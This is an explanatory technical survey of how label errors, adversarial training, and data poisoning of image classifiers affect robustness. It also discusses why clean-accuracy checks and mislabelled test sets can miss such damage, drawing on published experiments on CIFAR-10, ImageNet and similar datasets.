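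### Adversarial training and wrong labels

If fitting wrong labels makes a network vulnerable to attack, a network that resists attacks should fail to fit some of those labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A network with standard training fitted the whole training set. A network trained adversarially, with perturbations of up to 0.3, misclassified 997 training pictures, 994 of which had random labels.

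Nearly all of its training errors were therefore on relabelled pictures. Adversarial training made memorising wrong labels harder in this experiment but did not prevent it. In a training set of 60,000 pictures, about 9,000 would have received random labels, and about 8,100 of those labels would be wrong. The network must have fitted more than four-fifths of these wrong labels.

It also has a drawback, because a mislabelled picture and a rare, correctly labelled one are hard to tell apart during training. An unusual breed of cat may resemble the dogs in the training set more than the other cats. Standard training memorises such pictures, which helps with similar ones in the test set. Sanyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on unaltered CIFAR-10 data with budgets that limit the total length of the change to a picture, not the change to each colour value.

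| | Standard training | Budget of 0.25 | Budget of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |
| Clean accuracy | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |

The network misclassified about 7,000 of the 50,000 training pictures at the largest budget. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in CIFAR-10 by looking through such failures, but most of the 7,000 pictures were surely labelled correctly. They also found pairs of very similar pictures, one from the training set and one from the test set, that the standard network classified correctly and the adversarially trained one got wrong. So adversarial training probably lowers clean accuracy partly because it keeps the network from memorising rare pictures.

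### Human mistakes and random mistakes

Most of these experiments used uniformly random errors, which are easy to produce but unlike the mistakes people make. Paleka and Sanyal compared random errors with human ones. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, in which three people labelled each picture and the majority label was kept. About 9% of these labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet34 networks on these labels, on the original labels, and on labels with the same share of uniformly random errors, until the networks fitted all the training labels.

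On both datasets, uniformly random label errors led to a higher adversarial error than human label errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. Experiments with random labels therefore probably overstate how much the same share of ordinary annotation errors would damage robustness.

The probable reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual pictures. Suppose half of all pictures belong to ten common kinds and the other half to a thousand rare kinds. One wrong label in a common kind can expose all the pictures of that kind to attack, which is 5% of the total, while one in a rare kind can expose only 0.05%. Paleka and Sanyal checked this on CIFAR-10 by scoring how unusual each picture is, based on how much worse a network does on it when the picture is left out of training. The pictures people had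 mislabelled had higher scores on average than the rest.

Human mistakes may lower clean accuracy more than random ones, because when annotators regularly confuse two classes, most of the labels on similar images can be wrong. A high share of human mistakes and a low share of random ones can therefore damage a model in quite different ways, and a developer can't tell from the error rate alone which kind of damage to expect.

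Sanyal and colleagues warn that an attacker could insert wrong labels to make a model vulnerable without lowering its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Paleka and Sanyal prove a limit on how much the attacker gains by choosing which labels to corrupt. Uniformly random errors at the same rate cause at least half as much adversarial error as the best-placed ones, provided that the perturbation budget is twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. By this measure, uniform errors are close to the worst case, while human mistakes are much less harmful.

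### Why correct labels are not enough

Correcting every label would not make an ordinary network robust. Tao and colleagues' standard network had no robust accuracy at 8/255 even though nobody had tampered with its training labels, and CIFAR-10 has so few natural labelling errors that they are unlikely to be the main cause. Sanyal and colleagues themselves say that networks are far more vulnerable than memorised wrong labels can explain.

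They suspect that standard training also produces overly simple boundaries between classes. A simple boundary can separate all the training pictures and still pass very close to many of them. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100, then grouped its predictions into the dataset's broader categories. It had a lower adversarial error at every budget they tried than a network trained on the broad categories. Both sets of labels were correct, so the difference came from the detail in the labels.

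*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 studies of how training data affect robustness. Besides wrong labels, it lists the number of training examples, the number of values in each example, how densely the examples of a class lie together and how far apart the classes are. Most of the studies varied one property at a time, so it is hard to say how much of a particular network's weakness comes from its labels.

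## Training on adversarially perturbed images

Poisoned images look normal and have correct labels, but they can still teach a network a wrong rule. They work because networks also learn from patterns that people don't notice, and an attacker can add those patterns to images of the wrong class.

### How a correct label can teach the wrong rule

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a *feature* as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it looks. Suppose there are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and $f$ has an average of zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

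$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if this remains true after the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Standard training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of feature, because both lower the loss. If pictures of cats tend to contain a faint texture, a network will use the texture along with the ears and whiskers. A small change can then add the texture to a picture of a dog, and the network will classify it as a cat although a person still sees a dog.

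Now suppose the altered dog picture is used for training and keeps its correct label. If every dog in the training set has the cat texture, a new network will learn to associate the texture with the label "dog". When shown an unaltered cat, which has the texture naturally, the network will tend to classify the cat as a dog. Correcting labels cannot repair this, because none of them is wrong.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered every training image in CIFAR-10 so that an already trained network misclassified it, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. They then trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the altered images.

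| Training pictures | Labels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | True | 94.56% |
| With random noise in the same budget | True | 90.52% |
| Adversarially perturbed | True | 6.25% |
| Adversarially perturbed | The first network's wrong answers | 75.69% |

The second row shows that small changes are not generally harmful. Random noise lowered accuracy by four points, while adversarial changes of the same maximum size made the network worse than guessing. The last row shows why adversarial changes had the larger effect. The labels in that set look wrong to a person, but training on them produced a fairly good classifier, so the perturbations must have contained information that also holds for ordinary pictures.

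Fowl and colleagues tested another explanation, that the first network's labels for any set of images might be enough to teach a new network where the boundaries between classes lie. They had the first network label photographs of house numbers and trained a new network on them, but the new network did not come close to the same accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The poisoned network classified 99.99% of its perturbed training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the unaltered versions. When the perturbations moved all images of one class towards a single other class, the network confused exactly those classes. Accuracy can fall below the 10% that guessing would give because the network has learned a rule that often leads to a particular wrong answer.

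The new network can be of a different type from the first. Five common types of convolutional network reached between 6.1% and 11.0% accuracy after training on the perturbed pictures, and between 34% and 53% when the perturbation budget was halved. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 66.56% to 36.63%, and to 1.45% when the perturbations moved each class towards one other class. Fowl and colleagues suspect that, without these fixed targets, the perturbations moved too many pictures towards the same few classes. Such patterns hardly help to tell the classes apart, so a network gains little from learning them.

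Some networks are much less susceptible than others. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao and colleagues also trained a simple fully connected network on their poisoned CIFAR-10 set. Its accuracy on clean test images was 57.6%, compared with 58.1% after training on clean data. The same poisoned set lowered the accuracy of VGG-16, a convolutional network, from 92.9% to 12.2%. A developer who tests a data source with a small, simple model could therefore miss a problem that would ruin the final model.

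### Are the patterns real features?

Relabelling perturbed pictures was originally a way to find out why adversarial examples exist. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 picture towards another class and labelled it as that class. In one version of the dataset they chose the new class at random, and in the other it depended only on the original class. Networks trained on either version did much better than chance on ordinary test pictures. The researchers concluded that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also distinguish the classes in ordinary pictures. Two networks trained on the same kind of data will probably both learn such patterns, which would explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another.

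In the version with random classes, the visible content of the pictures is at first unrelated to the new labels, but a perturbation might shift it slightly towards the new class. A network could then learn from faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5% accuracy, out of the 88% that the network reached. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that this can happen, but reply that it can't explain the other version, in which the visible content consistently indicates the wrong class and a small change can't reverse that.

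A more basic objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) found perturbations that fool one network but almost never fool another trained for the same task. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each image the next class in CIFAR-10's list as its new label, so that a cat was labelled "deer".

| Perturbations | Also fool a second network | New network gives the true class | New network gives the next class |
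|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Specific to one network | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The last two columns cover unaltered test pictures. A network that learns from the visible content of the relabelled pictures will label a cat "deer", because cats had that label in the training set, while one that learns from the perturbations will label it "cat". The new network learned almost nothing from the second kind of perturbation, so it relied on what people see. With ordinary perturbations it learned from both. The balance depended on how Nakkiran limited the changes. When he limited their total length instead of the change to each colour value, the network gave the true class more often than the next one (33.2% against 27.3%).

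Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features to learn. Each picture is all black or all white, with some pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can tell the two kinds apart even after very large changes to the pictures. But after a ResNet-18 had fitted 10,000 of them almost perfectly, changes of one hundredth of the colour scale reversed its answer on nearly every test picture. Memorising the wrong labels caused this, as in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments. After a single pass through the data, the network was still robust.

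Engstrom and colleagues answer that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so networks would still be vulnerable even if every fault in the training procedure were removed. They add that Nakkiran's result supports the link they had proposed, since the perturbations that don't fool a second network are also the ones that teach a new network nothing. Nakkiran also objects that their definition of non-robust features is empty, because under it every dataset has them. This objection is harder to answer, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves say that the definition doesn't fully match the intuitive idea. Later work still separates the two kinds of perturbation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that don't use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

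Nakkiran's figures imply that the useful patterns would cause most of the damage if every label were correct. Changing the labels in his relabelled training set back to the true ones only renames the classes, so it should rename the network's answers in the same way and change nothing else. The network would then classify about 40% of clean pictures correctly if trained with ordinary perturbations, and about 76% if trained with the network-specific kind. Nakkiran himself deduced, from the accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues had reported, that an attacker could leave every label correct and still make a network give a chosen wrong class for 43.7% of pictures. Fowl and colleagues' far lower accuracy of 6.25% probably reflects a more thorough search for harmful perturbations.

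### A worked example

A simple model shows how changes that hardly matter individually can together reverse a classifier's predictions. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example has one strong feature with mean $y$ and $d$ weak features, each with mean $\eta y$. The example here uses $\eta = 0.01$ and $d = 40{,}000$. Every feature also has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

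Let $\Phi(z)$ be the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right when the noise doesn't change the feature's sign, so its accuracy is $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$. A classifier that uses only one weak feature has an accuracy of $\Phi(0.01) = 50.4\%$, hardly better than guessing.

The best classifier multiplies each feature by its average for the class $+1$, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total:

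$$S = x_0 + 0.01\sum_{i=1}^{40{,}000} x_i$$

For an example of class $+1$, the strong feature contributes 1 to the average of $S$, and the weak ones contribute $40{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 4$. The variance is $1 + 40{,}000 \times 0.01^2$, which is also 5. The accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt5}\right) = \Phi(2.236) = 98.7\%.$$

The attacker now moves every weak feature in the training data by 0.02 towards the wrong class and leaves the strong feature alone. The average of a weak feature changes from $0.01y$ to $-0.01y$. The best classifier for this data gives the weak features negative weights:

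$$S' = x_0 - 0.01\sum_{i=1}^{40{,}000} x_i$$

On new examples with the same shift, both minus signs cancel. The average of $S'$ is again $1+4=5$, the variance is still 5 and the accuracy is 98.7%. On clean examples the weak features work against the strong one, which gives an average of $1-4=-3$ and an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-3}{\sqrt5}\right) = \Phi(-1.342) = 9.0\%.$$

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy on shifted data |
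|---|---|---|
| Learned from clean data | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Learned from shifted data | 9.0% | 98.7% |
| Strong feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The shift is only a fiftieth of the noise in each feature, and the strong feature remains as reliable as before, but the weak features together outweigh it four to one. A developer who took the verification data from the same shifted collection would measure 98.7% and see no problem.

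These figures are for a learner that uses the exact value of every average. A learner that estimated the averages from 50,000 examples would score nearly the same, about 98% on shifted data and 11% on clean data.

Moving the weak features by 0.02 towards the correct class does much less harm in this model. Their average becomes $0.03y$, so the learner gives them three times their proper weight. On clean data, the total has an average of 13 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{37}$, so accuracy is 98.4%. This kind of change harms real networks more than the model suggests. A ResNet-18 with standard training scored 61.35% when Tao and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 picture towards its own class, and 15.70% when they perturbed the pictures towards other classes.

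### Adversarial training as a defence

Each original picture lies within the attacker's budget of its perturbed version. A developer who trains on the worst change to each perturbed picture, within the same budget, therefore also prepares the network for the original. Tao and colleagues state this as a bound. If $D$ is the original data and $\hat D$ the perturbed data, then for every classifier $f$

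$$R_{\text{nat}}(f, D) \ \le\ R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat D).$$

The left side is the natural risk on the original data, and the right side is one minus the robust accuracy on the perturbed data. Adversarial training is meant to make the right side small, which forces the left side down too.

In the two-Gaussian model, suppose a developer trains adversarially on the shifted data with a budget of 0.02. The attack used in training can move each weak feature's average from $-0.01y$ back to $+0.01y$, so any weight on that feature, positive or negative, lowers worst-case accuracy. The best linear classifier therefore ignores the weak features. The same attack can lower the strong feature's average from 1 to 0.98, so the robust accuracy on the shifted data is $\Phi(0.98) = 83.6\%$. By the bound, accuracy on clean data is at least that high, and the actual figure is 84.1%.

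Real networks recover in much the same way. The table gives the clean accuracy of the ResNet-18 networks from *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, in which Tao and colleagues used a budget of 8/255. The Tiny-ImageNet dataset has 200 classes.

| Dataset | Standard training, clean data | Standard training, poisoned data | Adversarial training, clean data | Adversarial training, poisoned data |
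|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.38% | 11.13% | 84.08% | 82.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.64% | 34.80% | 59.19% | 57.32% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64.03% | 34.87% | 47.23% | 45.14% |

With adversarial training, the poison lowered accuracy by only one or two points. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also almost unchanged, at 51.3% with poisoning and 52.0% without it.

Adversarial training worked against quite different perturbations. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao and colleagues compared six kinds on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was between 9.4% and 61.4% with standard training, and between 82.8% and 86.7% with adversarial training. One of the six was a faint random pattern, made without any knowledge of the photographs and identical for all pictures of a class. With standard training, the network learned this pattern as a shortcut, like the camera traces in the shampoo-bottle pictures, and its accuracy fell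 to 10.1%. Adversarial training raised this to 84.6%, because the training attack can remove a pattern that fits within the perturbation budget.

Fowl and colleagues tried seven defences against their strongest CIFAR-10 poison, and adversarial training worked far better than the others. A ResNet-18 reached 83.01% accuracy with adversarial training and 24.61% with the second-best defence, which limits how much each training picture can influence the parameters and adds noise to the updates. Blurring the pictures, adding random noise, cutting pieces out and blending pictures together all left accuracy below 16%.

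However, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on untouched data by ten points for CIFAR-10 and about 17 points for the other two datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. If a developer requires 90% accuracy, a model trained this way may still fall short, even if it would have been useless without the defence. Adversarial training also requires more computation, can increase differences in accuracy between groups, and has made backdoors more effective in some experiments.

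The bound also requires the developer's budget to be at least as large as the attacker's, which the developer usually doesn't know. In practice, a smaller budget may be enough. When Tao and colleagues gave the attacker a budget of 0.5, measured as the total length of the change, the best training budget was between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the kind of perturbation. Budgets below the best one left much of the damage in place, and budgets above it slightly reduced accuracy.

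### Perturbations that weaken adversarial training

The bound covers clean accuracy but not robust accuracy on the original data. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, showed that an attacker can exploit this gap by strengthening the non-robust features instead of reversing them. They call these changes hypocritical perturbations, a name they also use for changes to verification images that hide a model's mistakes.

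In the two-Gaussian model, the attacker moves every feature by 0.02 towards the correct class. The strong feature's average becomes $1.02y$ and each weak feature's becomes $0.03y$. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 then applies the worst-case perturbation, which moves every feature back by 0.02. This restores the original data exactly, with averages of $1y$ and $0.01y$, so the learner produces the ordinary classifier, which relies mostly on weak features.

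That classifier is 98.7% accurate on clean data, but an attack on the test data can reverse every weak feature. The average of $S$ then falls to $0.98-4=-3.02$, and robust accuracy is $\Phi(-3.02/\sqrt5)$, or 8.8%. Without the poison, adversarial training would have produced the classifier that uses only the strong feature, which is 83.6% accurate under attack.

Tao and colleagues propose a larger training budget. In the model, 0.03 is enough, because a perturbation of that size can cancel a weak feature strengthened to $0.03y$. In general, a budget of $2\varepsilon$, twice the attacker's, is sufficient, because any image within $\varepsilon$ of an original is within $2\varepsilon$ of its perturbed version.

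They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Training data | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Strengthened non-robust features | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Strengthened non-robust features | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The poison raised clean accuracy by six percentage points while lowering robust accuracy by more than eleven. A tester who looked only at clean accuracy would have preferred the poisoned network. The same happened on three other datasets. On the house-number pictures, for example, clean accuracy rose from 93.95% to 96.06% and robust accuracy fell from 50.50% to 35.43%.

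Four older kinds of poisoned images, including Fowl and colleagues', barely affected adversarial training, leaving robust accuracy between 44.8% and 47.3%. The new perturbations, however, were much less effective against standard training, which still reached 75.92% clean accuracy. An attacker who doesn't know how the developer will train therefore has to choose which kind of damage to aim for.

The larger budget restored the robustness, but clean accuracy was eight points lower than the poisoned network's and two points lower than that of the network trained on clean data. A suitable budget is also hard to find. Tao and colleagues found 14/255 by trying several budgets, each of which required a new round of adversarial training. They also knew that the attacker had used 8/255, which a developer with untrusted data would have to guess.

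### When only part of the set is poisoned

Most of these experiments perturbed every training image. A company can do this to its own images before publishing them, but someone who uploads images to the internet usually controls only some of what a developer collects. Fowl and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on a mix of clean and poisoned images and compared them with classifiers trained on the clean images alone.

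| Share of clean pictures | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, whole mixture | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

Including 10% clean pictures prevented the collapse, and the CIFAR-10 network scored 85.34% instead of 6.25%. The poisoned pictures added almost nothing to training but did little harm, much as if the developer had discarded them.

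The two-Gaussian model fails here. If 10% of its examples are clean and 90% are shifted, a classifier that weights each feature by its average scores only 12% on clean data. Deep networks can fit more complicated rules than a weighted sum, and they may learn to treat clean and perturbed images differently.

An attacker who controls a modest share of a dataset is therefore unlikely to ruin overall accuracy this way. Poisoning a fifth of CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy by about one point, which could easily pass for normal variation. Poisoning nine-tenths lowers it by nine points, and whether anyone notices depends on the required score.

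The damage is more serious when it falls on a few classes. Fowl and colleagues altered only the pictures of certain people in a face-recognition dataset, and accuracy for those people fell from 86% to 8%. If those people made up 1% of the verification data, overall accuracy would fall by less than one point.

Adversarial training on a mixture of clean and perturbed pictures follows a similar pattern. When trained on fully clean data, Tao and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 50.6% under a weaker attack than AutoAttack. It had the same accuracy with hypocritical perturbations in 20% of the training pictures, but only 41.5% with perturbations in 90%. Clean pictures from a trusted source are a useful defence against both kinds of poison, and they don't lower clean accuracy. For standard training, Tao and colleagues had already found in 2021 that adding more clean house-number pictures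 steadily improved a network trained on poisoned ones.

### Unlearnable examples

A photographer or a social media company could use the same perturbations to protect pictures before publishing them, so that anyone who trains on them without permission gets a poor model. In 2021, Huang and colleagues introduced one such method, called *unlearnable examples*. It changes each picture to make its loss small, so a network learns little from the visible content. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 pictures protected this way scored 19.85%, while one trained on pictures with their own perturbations scored 6.25%.

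Someone who publishes protected pictures wants training on them to fail, so every defence against poisoning is also a way round the protection. In Tao and colleagues' 2022 tests, adversarial training on Huang and colleagues' unlearnable pictures gave 83.67% clean accuracy, slightly more than the 82.17% from unprotected pictures. Mixing in unprotected pictures also weakens the protection. When they made up only 10% of the training set, Fowl and colleagues' perturbations lowered accuracy by about nine points. Protection is more promising for one person's face, since the collector may have no unaltered picture of that person.

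Fu and colleagues responded in 2022 with unlearnable examples designed to withstand adversarial training. The publisher must still anticipate how others will train. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, from 2026, is relevant to choosing a perturbation, because a change that only exploits a flaw in one network is unlikely to disrupt the training of another.

The measurements above date from 2021 and 2022, so they can't show how well current protections hold against current training methods. Collectors also have an advantage over time, because they can keep the images they have downloaded until someone finds a way to train on them, and the publisher can't alter those copies.

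## Measuring clean accuracy: what it catches and what it misses

A clean-accuracy check on unaltered, correctly labelled images will usually expose a network whose whole training set was bad. It is less reliable when the accuracy loss is small, when the verification labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, or when the network fails only on inputs that rarely appear in the verification set.

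### The three flaws side by side

Tao and colleagues trained the same types of network on random-pixel, randomly labelled, poisoned and clean versions of the same pictures. On CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, VGG-16, the larger WideResNet-28-10, and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 3,072 units each. They repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. As a baseline, they also tested untrained networks with random parameters.

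The verification pictures were always unaltered. There were 26,032 for SVHN and 10,000 for each of the other datasets. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, and most values are averages of five training runs.

| Dataset and network | Classes | Untrained | Random pixels | Random labels | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 94.4 |
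| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 12.2 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 10 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 10 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 10 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 41.4 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 76.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 64.0 |

In 17 of the 21 cases with bad training data, accuracy was within about two points of guessing, no better than that of untrained networks. Tao and colleagues switched off weight decay and random cropping for the random-pixel and random-label sets, so the training conditions were not identical. But even with both switched on, the networks could not have learned a rule that the data did not contain.

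Scores varied the most between runs after training on random pixels. On SVHN, their standard deviation was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.2 after training on random labels. Even an unusually good run would have scored far below any sensible requirement.

Three of the other four cases, the poisoned ResNet-18s on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, scored well above guessing but 29 to 55 percentage points below the networks trained on clean data. Whether a developer would notice depends on what accuracy they expect. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, guessing gives 0.5%, so 34.9% could look like a respectable start to someone who doesn't know that clean data would give 64.0%. A developer can avoid this problem by setting a minimum accuracy in advance.

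The remaining case is the fully connected network, whose accuracy fell only half a point, from 58.1% to 57.6%. This is more than the variation between runs, so the poison probably had a small effect. But no realistic requirement would fall between those two scores, and a tester with a single network and 10,000 pictures could not have told them apart. An honest check therefore catches total corruption in most of these cases, but not all.

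### When the loss is smaller than the margin of error

A verification set contains only a sample of the pictures that a model could meet, so the model's score depends partly on luck. If the sample consists of $n$ randomly chosen pictures and the measured accuracy is $a$, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For the ResNet-18 that scored 94.4% on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the margin of error is 0.45 percentage points. It would be 1.0 points with 2,000 pictures and 2.0 points with 500.

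Poisoning a fifth of CIFAR-10 lowered the clean accuracy of Fowl and colleagues' network by 0.9 percentage points. That is twice the margin of error for a test set of 10,000 pictures, but less than the margin for 2,000. Most developers would not see the drop, because they have no unpoisoned copy of their data on which to train a network for comparison.

A developer with a trusted older model can compare it with the new one more precisely by testing both on the same pictures. Only pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose there are 200 of these among 10,000, and the old model is right on 125 and the new one on 75. The new model is then 0.5 points worse, with a margin of $1.96\sqrt{200}/10{,}000$, or 0.28 points. If each model had its own set of 10,000 pictures, the margin would be about 0.64 points, and the difference could easily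 be chance. Even a real difference doesn't prove that the new data are bad, since two training runs on the same data rarely give the same score. For Tao and colleagues' convolutional networks on clean CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.1 points.

Wrong labels can also do too little harm to measure. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) used 8,000 training pictures and 2,000 test pictures from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small grey pictures of clothing. They gave between 5% and 20% of the training pictures a random wrong label, then trained three kinds of classifier that are simpler than deep networks. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) compare weighted sums of the pixel values, while the random forest combines the answers of 100 decision trees. The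 table shows their accuracy on clean test pictures.

| Dataset | Classifier | No wrong labels | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
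| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

With 20% wrong labels, the two linear classifiers lost between 5 and 7 points of clean accuracy, clearly more than chance would explain. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points, which is within its margin of error of about 1.0 points on the digits and 1.6 on the clothing. On the clothing, it scored higher with 20% wrong labels than with 5%. We can't tell from these figures whether the wrong labels harmed the forest at all.

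Luck matters even more when the requirement is strict, like the 99.9% that Tao and colleagues imagine. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 99.9% makes ten mistakes in 10,000 pictures on average, but about 3% of the time it makes four or fewer. A developer who wants to be reasonably sure that a model exceeds 99.9% should therefore accept no more than four mistakes. This limit only makes sense if practically every verification label is right.

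### When the verification labels are wrong too

Real verification labels are rarely that good. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had people check suspicious labels among the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set, and the checkers did not confirm 54 of them. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the labels with about 50 human answers per picture, and for 0.8% of pictures the most common answer was a different class. If the labels are wrong in these cases, a model that recognised every object would score between 99.2% and 99.5% and fail a 99.9% requirement.

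Random errors in the verification labels make a good model look worse than it is. Suppose the model's true accuracy is $a$, a share $r$ of the verification labels are wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other $m-1$ classes. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)\,\frac{r}{m-1}.$$

The first term is the share of pictures for which both the model and the label are right. The second is the small share for which both give the same wrong class. With ten classes, a true accuracy of 95% and 10% wrong labels, the terms are 85.5% and 0.06%, so the model scores about 85.6%. A developer who requires 90% accuracy would reject the model even though it meets the requirement. Someone who knows $r$ can solve the formula for $a$ and recover the 95%.

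Systematic errors can instead make measured accuracy higher than true accuracy if they occur in both the training and the verification labels. In the earlier example, annotators mislabel 60% of the pictures in one of ten classes, and the network gets that whole class wrong. If it makes no other mistakes, its true accuracy is 90%. If the same annotators labelled the verification pictures, 60% of the network's wrong answers match the labels, and it scores 96%. A network that classified every picture correctly would score 94%. The developer would choose the worse network, and a larger verification set from the same annotators would make the developer more confident in that choice.

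Poisoned pictures can cause the same problem when the developer splits one perturbed collection into training and verification data. The 98.7% score in the two-Gaussian model is an example.

### Label errors in public test sets

Northcutt and colleagues searched for label errors in ten widely used test sets, six of them image sets. An algorithm flagged examples for which a trained model gave another class a suspiciously high probability. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed it. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. It was close to 6% in both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

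These estimates are probably too low. A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes gives the wrong label a high probability, so the algorithm doesn't flag the picture. When experts examined 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the algorithm had not flagged, they found something wrong with 16% of the labels.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked ImageNet more thoroughly in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 pictures in its validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing. The annotators saw suggestions from several models. Guo analysed both this relabelling and an older one, in which people had accepted or rejected classes that models proposed.

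| Study | Method | Share of ImageNet labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | Crowd workers checked flagged pictures | 5.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Experts checked flagged and unflagged samples | About 20% |
| Volkov and colleagues | Annotators relabelled every picture | About 12% |
| Guo | Same relabelling, without unclear pictures | 11.1% |
| Guo | Older relabelling | 15.7% |

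The figures differ partly because the studies define a wrong label differently. In more than half of the errors that the experts found among unflagged pictures, the picture showed both the labelled class and another one. Volkov and colleagues count such a label as correct but incomplete, for example "computer mouse" for a picture of a desk that also shows a keyboard, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt. They found several valid labels for 33.3% of the pictures and no valid one for 3.8%. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports similar figures, roughly 40% and 5%, for 625 of the 1,000 classes.

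Even careful annotators disagree. In Guo's analysis, the two relabellings agreed for only 86% of the pictures on whether the original label was right. ImageNet therefore has no precise error rate yet, but all of these estimates are far larger than the sampling margin of error, which is less than half a percentage point for 50,000 pictures.

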